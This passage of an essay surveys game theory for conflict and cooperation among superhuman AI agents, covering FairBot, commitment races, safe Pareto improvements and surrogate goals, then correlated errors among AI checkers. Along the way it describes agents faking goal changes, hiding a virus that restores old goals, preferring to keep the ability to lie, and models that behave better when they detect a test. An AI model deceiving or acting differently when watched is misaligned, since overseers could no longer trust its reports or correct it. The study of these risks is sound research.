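CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it is of little use between strangers. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make the other arm against it. Superhuman agents from different developers would hardly ever match exactly.

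Barasz and colleagues therefore study a program called FairBot, which looks at what the other program will do instead of how its text reads. FairBot restrains itself if it can prove that the other program will restrain itself towards FairBot, and arms otherwise. Suppose that A and B each submit a FairBot, written in different programming languages. Let *S* be the sentence "both programs restrain themselves". The exchange goes like this:

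1. Each program reads the other's code. The code shows that A's program will restrain itself if there is a proof that B's will, and the other way round.
2. If there were a proof of *S*, it would contain a proof about each program. Both programs would find what they were looking for and restrain themselves. So if *S* is provable, *S* is true.
3. The programs search for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Those axioms are strong enough to prove the conclusion of step 2 from the two pieces of code.
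4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, states that if Peano arithmetic proves "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", then it also proves *S*.
5. A proof of *S* therefore exists. Both programs find it and restrain themselves, and each side gets 3.

Löb's theorem guarantees that each FairBot's search for a proof will succeed, and FairBot arms only if that search fails, so neither program arms. This looks circular, because each program's choice seems to depend on the other's, and mutual arming seems equally consistent at first. Levine admits to finding the theorem deeply surprising.

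*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) separately considers whether the pair is an equilibrium. Suppose B replaces its FairBot with a program that arms. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, it cannot prove that the new program will restrain itself. A's FairBot therefore arms too, and B gets 1 instead of 3.

FairBot restrains itself towards a program that always restrains itself, which Barasz and colleagues count as a fault because FairBot could have armed and got 5. They designed another program, PrudentBot, which restrains itself only if it can also prove that its opponent would arm against a program that always arms. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but arms against programs that always restrain themselves, so cooperation by proof doesn't depend on the agents being kind.

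### How far the proofs reach

FairBot as described may need unlimited time to search for proofs. The 2016 paper proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs that stop searching at a fixed proof length, and two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine says that how high it must be is an open problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to check results about programs with limited proof searches, though some of its results depend on unanswered questions about proof length. These programs are a few lines long, whereas a superhuman agent might be a neural network with trillions of parameters, and there may be no short proof of anything interesting about its behavior.

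Agents could use simulation instead of proof. Suppose each program has a 1 per cent chance of restraining itself immediately, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. This creates a chain of nested simulations, which stops after about 100 levels on average. The innermost program restrains itself and all the others copy it, so both sides always cooperate. However, a program that always arms can exploit such an agent 1 per cent of the time. Levine reports that supporters consider this approach more robust than proof and less mind-bending.

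The agents may also be able to cooperate with less than full access to each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive only a probability for each program their opponent might be. Full transparency gives the FairBot setting, and no transparency gives the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. In their experiments, greater transparency increased how much cooperation an equilibrium could sustain. It also increased cooperation in an evolutionary model, in which programs that score well become more common. So imperfect inspection might still help, at least in a game this simple.

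Binding programs would also solve the problem of the growing data centre. B could put its forces under a program that gives A 0.6 in every period as long as A's program never attacks. B would want to do this because it gets 4 from the deal and only 3 from war. A pair of programs could rule out surprise attacks in the same way. This works only if the program that A reads controls B's weapons for all ten periods, and B cannot replace it or secretly build other weapons.

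Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the FairBot paper, argues more broadly that sufficiently intelligent agents could reason about one another's code and coordinate so closely that they behaved almost like a single agent. He argues that humans couldn't take part because they can't reason reliably about such code. Levine supports the comparison with humans by arguing that programs can in principle be fully transparent to one another, while people have to rely on tone of voice, facial expressions, contracts and audits. But extending the FairBot result to superintelligence is a guess about engineering, because the theorem concerns small programs that people designed to be easy to reason about.

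### Changing what the agents want

B is tempted to break the ten-period deal because in the second period it still wants the whole prize. Miller and colleagues argue that agents might deal with such temptations by changing their own goals.

An agent can gain by changing its goals, even judged by the goals it has now. Behaving differently while keeping the same goals may not be enough, because other agents respond to the goals themselves. Suppose an agent wants Alice's help and promises her a reward. Once she has helped, the agent gains nothing by giving her the reward, so Alice doesn't believe the promise. If the agent visibly alters itself so that it hates breaking promises, Alice will help. The agent then has to give her the reward, but it may still end up better off by its original standards.

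Miller and colleagues expect an agent to make such a change only if the change serves its old goals. This will usually require that the agent cares how others treat it and that others can at least partly observe its goals. An agent that already dominates everyone else has no reason to make the change.

Agents could go further and merge their goals. In one example, an agent that wants only paperclips allies with one that wants only thumbtacks. Both rewrite themselves to value the two products equally, because each expects to get more of its own product through the alliance than it could make alone. A and B could instead build a joint successor, check its code together, hand their weapons and factories over to it, and shut themselves down so that neither could break the deal.

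The successor's goal would need careful wording. If the successor valued paperclips and thumbtacks equally and paperclips took slightly less steel, it might make only paperclips. A safer goal would allocate 60 per cent of the steel to paperclips and 40 per cent to thumbtacks.

Miller and colleagues raise several problems with their own proposal. An agent would do even better by pretending to change, so others will demand evidence that is hard to fake. It might really change but hide a virus that later restores its old goals. A merged agent may also agree to further changes that its founders would have hated. In their example, the two allies meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because by their merged standards the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips, so the original paperclip agent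 has helped to create a world without paperclips.

Not every agent would want to be honest or easy to read, either. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the attacker knows that the agent can't lie, it leaves a strong castle alone and destroys a weak one, because even silence reveals weakness. If the agent can lie, the attacker learns nothing and only raids the surrounding fields. An agent that would much rather be raided than face a 50% chance of destruction will prefer to remain able to lie, even if everyone knows that it can.

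### The argument, premise by premise

| | Premise | Status | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If war is costly, some settlement is better for both sides. | Theorem (Fearon) | One true chance of victory, no taste for gambling, a divisible prize |
| 2 | Rational agents miss such settlements mainly because of private information or broken promises. | Argument (Fearon), not a theorem | Each side acts as a single rational agent |
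| 3 | With conditional disclosure, private information need not cause war. | Theorem (DiGiovanni and Clifton) | Disclosures nobody can fake, shared prior beliefs, binding devices |
| 4 | Programs that read each other can sustain mutual restraint. | Theorem (Barasz and colleagues) | Exact source code, a sound proof system, enough time to search |
| 5 | Superhuman agents will be able to read one another well enough. | Engineering guess | Their code or behaviour is simple enough to check |
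| 6 | The program or successor that an agent shows will be the one in control. | Engineering guess | No hidden weapons, copies or switches |
| 7 | The agents will adopt such arrangements before a war starts. | Conjecture about incentives | They can agree on one arrangement, and in time |

The theorems show that a solution exists for agents with the right abilities. Premises 5 and 6 are about whether superhuman agents would have those abilities. Greater capability could plausibly help with both, though it would also help agents hide things. Building a joint successor depends on these premises too, because A and B have to understand what they are building and be sure that neither keeps anything back.

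Premise 7 is harder to defend by pointing to the agents' intelligence. Duclaux and colleagues show that mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma even when agents can read each other's source code. If A submits a program that always arms, B can do no better than to submit one too. Optimists can reply that agents able to talk would agree to switch to the better equilibrium. Fearon similarly thinks it far-fetched that two states would fail to reach an outcome they both preferred if coordination were the only problem.

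In the bargaining game, the two sides face a conflict of interest as well as a coordination problem, because there are many peaceful outcomes and they rank them differently. With the numbers from the first example, A prefers the settlement that gives it 0.7, and B prefers the one that gives A only 0.5. Binding commitments let either side insist on its favourite, and if both do so before reading the other's commitment, they will fight over a prize they could have shared.

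## Causes of conflict that greater capability does not remove

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) doubt that capability alone would prevent wars that every side regrets, partly because the sides' binding commitments could clash. Their analysis comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that studies cooperation failures between AI systems.

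### A fault tree for rational agents

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton uses a fault tree to work backwards from a costly conflict to the conditions that could produce it. Clifton assumes only that each agent maximises its expected payoff given its own beliefs. Fearon made the further assumption that rational rivals will find an efficient equilibrium if there is one. Without that assumption, the tree includes more possible causes of conflict.

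| Cause of costly conflict | Example | Would full disclosure and binding commitment remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | B is strong but can't or won't prove it | Yes |
| Promises that don't bind | A attacks now because B will soon be too strong to hold to a deal | Yes |
| A prize that nobody can divide or raffle | Two countries want one holy site, and the loser of a draw would fight anyway | Yes, if the agents can also draw lots |
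| A bad equilibrium | Both arm because each expects the other to arm | No |
| Miscoordination | Two drivers head for each other, and each expects the other to swerve | No |
| Fear of punishment for cooperating | An agent arms because it suspects that its rival punishes anyone who offers to cooperate | No |

Clifton argues informally that the list is complete, apart from a few implausible cases. If agents have no secrets and can make conditional commitments and draw lots together, there is an equilibrium for every efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. So if every equilibrium is wasteful, the agents must either have secrets or lack at least one of those two abilities. If an efficient equilibrium exists and the agents still fight, they have either settled on a worse equilibrium or failed to reach any equilibrium.

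Clifton thinks it unlikely that agents able to coordinate would settle on a bad equilibrium. He finds it even less plausible that they would avoid cooperating for fear of punishment, since this requires a rival that would treat FairBot, which cooperates conditionally, worse than a program that always arms. The remaining cause is miscoordination, which is most dangerous when agents make incompatible commitments.

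### Promises that cannot all be kept

Suppose A and B can divide a prize worth 1. Each commits to demanding either 0.8 or 0.2 without seeing the other's choice. If both demand 0.2, they split the prize evenly. If both demand 0.8, they fight until nothing is left.

| | B demands 0.8 | B demands 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 0.8** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 0.8, B gets 0.2 |
| **A demands 0.2** | A gets 0.2, B gets 0.8 | A gets 0.5, B gets 0.5 |

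In each of the two peaceful equilibria, one agent demands 0.8 and the other 0.2, but each agent prefers the equilibrium in which it gets 0.8. If nothing distinguishes A from B, the only equilibrium in which they behave alike is mixed, meaning that each chooses its demand at random. Let *p* be the probability that B demands 0.8. A then expects 0.8(1 − *p*) from demanding 0.8, and 0.2*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) from demanding 0.2. These are equal when *p* is 0.6. Each agent therefore demands 0.8 with probability 0.6, and they fight 36 per cent of the time. Each expects 0.32, although each would get 0.5 if both demanded 0.2.

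An agent would do no better here if it were smarter. It can already work out every payoff, but it also needs to know the other agent's choice, which the other agent hasn't revealed.

Agents that aren't in equilibrium can do even worse. If A thinks B is equally likely to demand 0.8 or 0.2, A expects 0.4 from demanding 0.8 and 0.35 from demanding 0.2. If B thinks the same about A, both demand 0.8 and war is certain, even though neither has miscalculated.

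If the agents could demand any share, two demands of one half would also be an equilibrium, and superhuman agents might well settle on it as the obvious choice. But what counts as an equal division is often unclear. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but use different theories of bargaining to decide who is a bully. Suppose that A can use any amount of energy, while B has no use for more than half of the supply. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two agents' gains, which gives each agent half of the energy. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both agents the same fraction of the most each could gain, which means two-thirds of the energy for A and one-third for B. If A will fight for two-thirds and B for half, their claims add up to seven-sixths of the supply.

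Being able to read each other's code doesn't help if the agents have to choose their programs before they read. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants scheduling a meeting for their owners. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second slot is the other way round, and the third is worth 1 to both. A flexible program might hold out for its owner's favourite slot but give way to a program that cannot give way itself. If each side expects the other to submit a flexible program, each does best to submit one that cannot give way. The two programs then insist on different slots, and no meeting is scheduled.

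DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, considers two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource before either can see what the other has done. Each could instead promise to withdraw its demand if the two clashed, but rivals would ask for more from an AI known to back down, so each may prefer a demand that it can't withdraw.

### The advantage of committing first

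If A commits to demanding 0.8 and B finds out before choosing, B can do no better than demand 0.2. A then gets 0.8 instead of the 0.32 it would expect from choosing blindly. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) credits the economist Thomas Schelling, writing in 1956, with the idea that a bargainer can gain by binding itself. Kokotajlo calls the resulting scramble to commit first a commitment race, and compares the winner to a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. A commitment comes first if the other agent has learned of it by the time it chooses, regardless of clock time.

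The agents would all be better off if everyone thought longer and learned more before committing, but each gains by committing first. Kokotajlo therefore expects some commitments to come much too early. Two agents might be highly capable by the time they meet and still be bound by commitments they made when they were much less capable.

Even if humans seldom carry out ruinous threats, Kokotajlo argues that AIs may be different, because humans can't make lifelong commitments at will, whereas an AI may only have to alter its code. He adds that concern for reputation may restrain AIs less if their threats are devastating enough. He thinks commitment races might be a big problem, but he isn't certain.

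Updateless reasoning is one proposed way to avoid conflict. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned what others had done. It can refuse a threat even if giving in would now leave it better off, so a rival that foresees this has no reason to threaten it. Yudkowsky has suggested a milder policy for agents that disagree about fairness. If A thinks an even split is fair and B demands 0.6 of the total, A accepts with a probability slightly less than five-sixths. B then expects slightly less than 0.5 and gains nothing by demanding more than half, but they still clash about one time in six.

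Both policies deter only rivals that predicted them before making their own commitments. Kokotajlo also points out that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. A real agent can't foresee everything that follows from its policy, so it has to decide how long to think before adopting one, and it is again under pressure to hurry.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, argues that superintelligent agents need not rush to commit. An agent can avoid looking at its rivals' commitments until it has thought through its own, and it can limit the damage from a clash by punishing in proportion. In the post's example, each side demands 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49 per cent, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51, so both end up with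 47 per cent. By the same arithmetic, if both demanded 60 per cent, each would get 20 per cent, and if both demanded two-thirds or more, neither would get anything.

Within days, the post's author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent can gain by yielding to rivals that committed before they could have known it would yield, so rash commitments may benefit those rivals after all. This leaves the more modest claim that proportionate punishment can stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

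### Abilities that arrive late or only in part

Full disclosure and binding commitment would deal with secrets and broken promises, but agents may not have these abilities when they need them. Early AI systems might be able to start a destructive war long before they can inspect a rival's code or design a trustworthy successor. Clifton thinks that in the meantime they might be little better than humans at avoiding war. Whether such a period occurs depends on the order in which AI systems gain these abilities, which nobody can forecast with much confidence.

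An agent may also lose its lead by becoming transparent. Suppose an agent needs a year to rebuild itself in a form that others can check, and a rival that skips this work doubles its industry in the same year. Both might prefer everyone to be transparent, but neither wants to be overtaken. Clifton finds this most plausible early on, when several AI systems are growing quickly and small delays matter a lot.

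A third obstacle, which might last indefinitely, is that there may be no short description of whether a vast and complex civilisation of AIs would fight over something. The only way to find out would then be to simulate it in many hypothetical crises, which would take a great deal of computation. Even for much simpler systems, *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that it may be impractical to require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, as conditional commitments do.

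Partial progress could even make war more likely. Suppose that A can demand 0.3 from B and threaten an attack in which A would lose 0.2 and B would lose 0.5. Three in ten agents in B's position never give in, and A can't tell which ones they are. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that A's threat binds it, the other seven also refuse, because their expected loss from refusing is 0.25, which is less than the 0.3 demanded. A has nothing to gain from threats, so it makes none. If better technology raises that chance to 70 per cent, those seven give in. A now expects to gain about 0.17 from each threat, and 21 per cent of its threats end in war, a share that rises to 30 per cent if its threats are certain to bind it.

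The wars would stop if A could also see which agents never give in, because A would leave those agents alone. Clifton therefore worries about agents that become more credible without becoming equally transparent. He says that some of the Center's internal models support this, but those models are unpublished, so they are weak evidence about how often it would happen.

### Agents that mind fighting less

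War is puzzling only if both sides dislike its results. In the first example of the previous section, both sides preferred any deal that gave A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. Now suppose that both agents are spiteful, and each cares only about how far ahead of the other it is. War gives A 0.5 and B 0.3 on average, so A expects to finish 0.2 ahead. A will accept only a deal that puts it at least 0.2 ahead, and B will accept only a deal that puts A at most 0.2 ahead. The only deal both would accept is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If each cared more about hurting the other than about its own share, no deal would be acceptable to both.

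An unforgiving agent causes a similar problem. It would rather punish its rival forever than accept less than its preferred settlement. Two unforgiving agents that want different settlements behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither chose to commit.

Clifton thinks such extreme preferences are unlikely. Milder ones are still dangerous, because they narrow the range of acceptable deals and so leave less room for error when agents have secrets or clashing demands. A taste for gambling has the same effect. Greater capability wouldn't necessarily remove any of these preferences, since an agent that enjoys a rival's losses has no obvious reason to change that preference. It might give up its spite in a bargain, but only if it expected the bargain to serve its spiteful goals.

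Training could select for spite by accident. If a developer trains agents in pairs and keeps the higher scorer from each pair, an agent that gives up 1 point to make its opponent lose 3 lowers its own score but improves its chance of being kept. Evolutionary theorists have described the same pressure among animals that compete for relative fitness. Developers could avoid this pressure by scoring agents on their own results, provided that this didn't make the agents less competitive. Spite might also come from human data if an AI mistook ordinary bargaining errors for a wish to see the other side lose. The Center on Long-Term Risk has a research agenda on how spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge in language models.

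### Why an ordinary fallback can backfire

Agents that fear a clash of commitments could agree in advance on what to do if one occurs. Clifton suggests layers of conditional commitments, in which agents whose first demands are incompatible try a second round of bargaining, then a third, and so on. This assumes that they can agree on the rules of the later rounds and that having a fallback doesn't make them greedier in the first.

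The second assumption can easily fail. Suppose A and B adopt a fallback that gives each a small payoff if both demand 0.8. The table shows what happens in the mixed equilibrium.

| Each agent's payoff if both demand 0.8 | Probability that an agent demands 0.8 | Probability of a clash | Each agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 per cent | 36 per cent | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 75 per cent | 56 per cent | 0.275 |
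| 0.2 | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 0.20 |

Making a clash between two agents less destructive leaves both worse off, because they take more risks. Insurers call this moral hazard. A fallback therefore helps reliably only if it does not change the agents' demands.

### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every agent at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. For example, two agents could make the same demands they would have made anyway, but replace any resulting war with a simulated one and honour its result. DiGiovanni sees a rough human precedent in single combat, where two champions fight in place of their armies.

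This approach is attractive because the agents don't have to agree on what is fair or predict who would have won. By contrast, tossing a coin for the 0.8 in the demand game would give each agent an expected 0.5, but neither will agree to it if each is confident that the other will back down. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the approach to an outsider who has to choose which of two games other people will play. The outsider can sometimes tell that one game is better without predicting the result of either.

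*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, the game with the two drivers, in which B can also concede, giving A a payoff of 8 and B a payoff of 0. B would never concede on its own, because swerving is always better for it. Under their agreement, the agents each write down "dare" or "swerve", reveal their answers simultaneously, and must then carry out the actions the agreement assigns to that pair of answers.

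| Answers | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| A dares, B swerves | A gets 5, B gets 1 | A gets 5, B gets 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | A gets 1, B gets 5 | A gets 3, B gets 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

If A writes "dare" and B writes "swerve", for instance, B really concedes and A pays B 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery between the original outcomes for both daring and both swerving. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so each agent has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Whatever they choose, neither is worse off than it would have been without the agreement.

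This method does nothing for the demand game. Three of its four outcomes already use up the whole prize, so any extra payment to one agent would have to come from the other. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld also describe a method that brings in an outside bettor. With the numbers from the demand game, it works as follows:

1. A and B commit to hand the whole prize to the holder of a certain contract if both of them demand 0.8. They divide it as usual after any other pair of demands.
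2. They sell the contract to an outsider. If the outsider expects a clash 36 per cent of the time, the contract is worth 0.36.
3. A and B take 0.18 each from the sale and then make their demands.

A clash still leaves both of them with nothing from the prize, so their incentives haven't changed and each still expects 0.32 from the game. The proceeds of the sale raise each one's expected total to 0.5. Nobody destroys anything, and the outsider breaks even on average.

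The scheme needs an outsider who can pay, can collect, and has no influence on the demands. It also requires that A and B make no other commitments before the sale and do not learn the price before they choose. In a society with no authority above its members, an outsider who could collect from two superhuman agents might be hard to find.

Agreements that replace one game with another also rest on the more basic assumption that agents will play two games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) states this assumption formally. It sounds reasonable for agents that look only at payoffs, but it could fail if agents respond to how a choice is described or to the fact that they are acting under an agreement.

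The agents also need to find such agreements and settle on one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) prove that even deciding whether a safe improvement exists is computationally hard in some settings. Their later paper gives efficient methods for several other settings and tests them on 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Letting the players pay each other made safe improvements much more common and more valuable. But it also tended to give them more to disagree about when they had to choose between several improvements, which brings back a milder form of the original bargaining problem.

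### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial answer to the problem of choosing between improvements. Each agent submits a program that contains its ordinary demand. If both programs allow renegotiation, they first compute what would happen if each kept its demand. If the result would be wasteful, each program lists the better outcomes it would accept, and they carry out one that is on both lists. If no outcome is on both lists, they use their original demands.

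DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent is willing to use a program that guarantees it at least the lowest payoff it could get from any efficient outcome. In the demand game that payoff is 0.2, so an agent would do no worse in a clash than by giving in. A payoff of 0.2 is far better than mutual destruction but well short of an even split.

The proof assumes that the agents read one another's code exactly, submit their programs independently, and are certain that no rival will treat them worse for being willing to renegotiate. According to DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda, unpublished work suggests that independence may not be essential, but the other assumptions are still in doubt. An agent that knows only that its rival is willing to renegotiate might bargain harder as a result. DiGiovanni also says that the algorithm behind the guarantee needs reworking because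 it offers rivals the fallback however much they demand, which encourages exploitation.

There is also no settled definition of an agreement that leaves demands unchanged. DiGiovanni describes an agent that demands 60 per cent whether or not its rival takes part, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known beforehand that the rival wouldn't. The agent's demand doesn't depend on what the rival does, but the prospect of a milder outcome if bargaining fails has still raised it, as in the demand game with a fallback.

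### Surrogate goals

Threats call for a slightly different remedy. Suppose that B threatens to destroy A's data centre unless A pays, and that carrying out the threat would cost B 0.2. A could build a successor that also hates anyone simulating clouds, which A doesn't mind. The successor gives in to threats to simulate clouds exactly as often as to threats against the data centre. If simulating clouds would cost B only 0.19, B does slightly better by threatening that instead. When the successor refuses to pay, B simulates clouds and A loses nothing it originally valued.

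The clouds are a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

A surrogate goal works only if B believes that the successor cares about it. If the successor gave in to threats against this goal less often than to threats against the data centre, B would go back to threatening the data centre, and if it gave in more often, B would gain by making more threats. An agent that knows threats can no longer hurt it may also bargain more recklessly, so DiGiovanni thinks A may have to adopt the surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. One possible advantage is that rivals could inspect the successor's goals instead of having to verify how it would have behaved in situations that never arose, though it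 is still unclear whether that would be enough.

### Whether agents would adopt these remedies in time

DiGiovanni thinks superhuman agents would probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he worries that earlier AI systems, or the humans who oversee them, might make this impossible first. His informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even with a lot of background material. The Center is still developing systematic tests.

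A seemingly sensible rule could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give that approval, the surviving AI could not adopt a surrogate goal, even one that would make the next round of threats harmless.

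## Accidents: better safeguards, shared flaws and greater complexity

A society of superhuman agents could keep every treaty it signed and still ruin itself by accident. A reactor can melt down, or a software error can cut off a continent's electricity, without anyone intending harm.

Optimists expect such accidents to become very rare. Each agent would make fewer mistakes than a human engineer and wouldn't get tired. Agents could check one another's work constantly, whereas a human inspector might visit once a year. They could keep backups of everything important, including themselves, and might repair in minutes a fault that would take a human team a week to diagnose. They could also share lessons much faster. After an air crash, investigators may need a year to find the cause, and airlines then have to retrain pilots. Software agents could send the correction to every member of the society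 the same afternoon.

Ordinary software already has some of these advantages, but a system that distributes corrections quickly can also spread mistakes quickly. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, many of which technicians had to repair by hand. Backups and mutual checks also offer little protection if they all fail for the same reason.

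### Five checkers with a flaw in common

Suppose five agents inspect every reactor design, and each misses 1 in 100 dangerous faults. If their misses are independent, meaning that one agent missing a fault doesn't change the chance that another misses it, then all five miss only one fault in ten billion (0.01^5).

Now suppose that a tenth of the misses have a shared cause that makes all five agents miss the same fault, such as an error in the physics data they all learned from. All five then miss about 0.1 × 0.01 of faults, or one in a thousand, which is ten million times as often as if their misses were independent. This is a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason.

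In general, if *n* checkers each miss a fault with probability *p*, and a fraction *b* of misses has a cause that affects them all, the chance that they all miss is approximately

*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)^*n*.

Adding checkers shrinks only the second term. A hundred checkers with the same shared cause of failure would still fail together about once in a thousand faults.

| Each checker misses | Fraction of misses with a shared cause | All five miss |
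|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | None | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in 100 | A tenth | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 1 in 10^15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | A tenth | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | All | 1 in 1,000 |

Making each checker ten times better makes the group 100,000 times better if the checkers are independent, but only ten times better if a tenth of misses still have a shared cause. In the last row, the agents have removed their individual mistakes but kept the shared ones, so each checker is ten times better but the group is no safer than before.

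Testing may not reveal how large the shared fraction is. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems that must be extremely reliable, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. To confirm a rate of one failure in ten billion, the agents would have to watch their checkers handle tens of billions of faults. They might do this in simulation, but the simulator could contain the same error as the checkers.

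### Separately written programs that failed together

The classic experiment on shared errors tested N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the programs vote on each output. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases.

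Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed at once. The students also named similar parts of the problem as the hardest, which suggests that some parts were hard for nearly everyone.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification,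 and some involved programs written by different companies' agents.

Voting still helped considerably. A single program failed in 387 of the million cases on average, while a majority vote among three failed in 131, about a third as many. More than two-thirds of the possible trios never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed less than once.

### Do better models make the same mistakes?

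For a society of superhuman agents, it matters a great deal whether shared errors become more or less common as agents improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined this in 130 language models that had answered the same multiple-choice questions. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions by chance, so they corrected for the agreement expected of independent models with the same accuracy. They compared each model with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

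Overlapping mistakes weaken mutual checking because a checker tends to approve errors it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time, but judged a more accurate model from Meta right only 67 per cent of the time.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend in a study of more than 350 models. In one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time expected from random guessing. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers and, where they knew it, shared architecture.

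Flawed questions could exaggerate this trend. If the official answer is wrong, good models will agree with one another and be marked wrong together. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a panel of four models was unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions, and that inspection confirmed four of the six as genuine shared errors. In one, all four models gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. The same panel was never unanimously wrong on 530 maths problems, so shared errors depend on the task.

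Larger panels don't escape the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. A standard formula converts such overlap into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth

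*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to about 2.2. However many judges with the same correlation joined the panel, it could never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, though, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of these errors may have been reasonable readings.

Studying models in pairs can also underestimate the risk that all of them fail together. Suppose that three checkers each miss half of all faults, and that any two of them both miss a quarter. If they were independent, all three would miss an eighth of faults together, but they could also miss a quarter together, or none, without changing the pairwise figures. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and gives an example in which 67 models all failed on the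 same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2 per cent. A calculation from their pairwise overlaps predicted 2.3 per cent. With only 17 such problems, the size of the gap is uncertain.

AI agents may start out less diverse than people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

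Nearly all of these figures come from benchmarks, and there is much less evidence from everyday use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that evidence about AI risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess, and that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. If agents behaved better when tested, a whole society of them could pass every inspection and then fail together afterwards.

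What is true of these models may not be true of superhuman agents. Today's models learn from similar text, which may explain much of the overlap. Agents that learned mainly from their own experiments might differ more, or they might converge on the same methods because those work best. Nobody knows which tendency would be stronger.

### Accidents that no single fault explains

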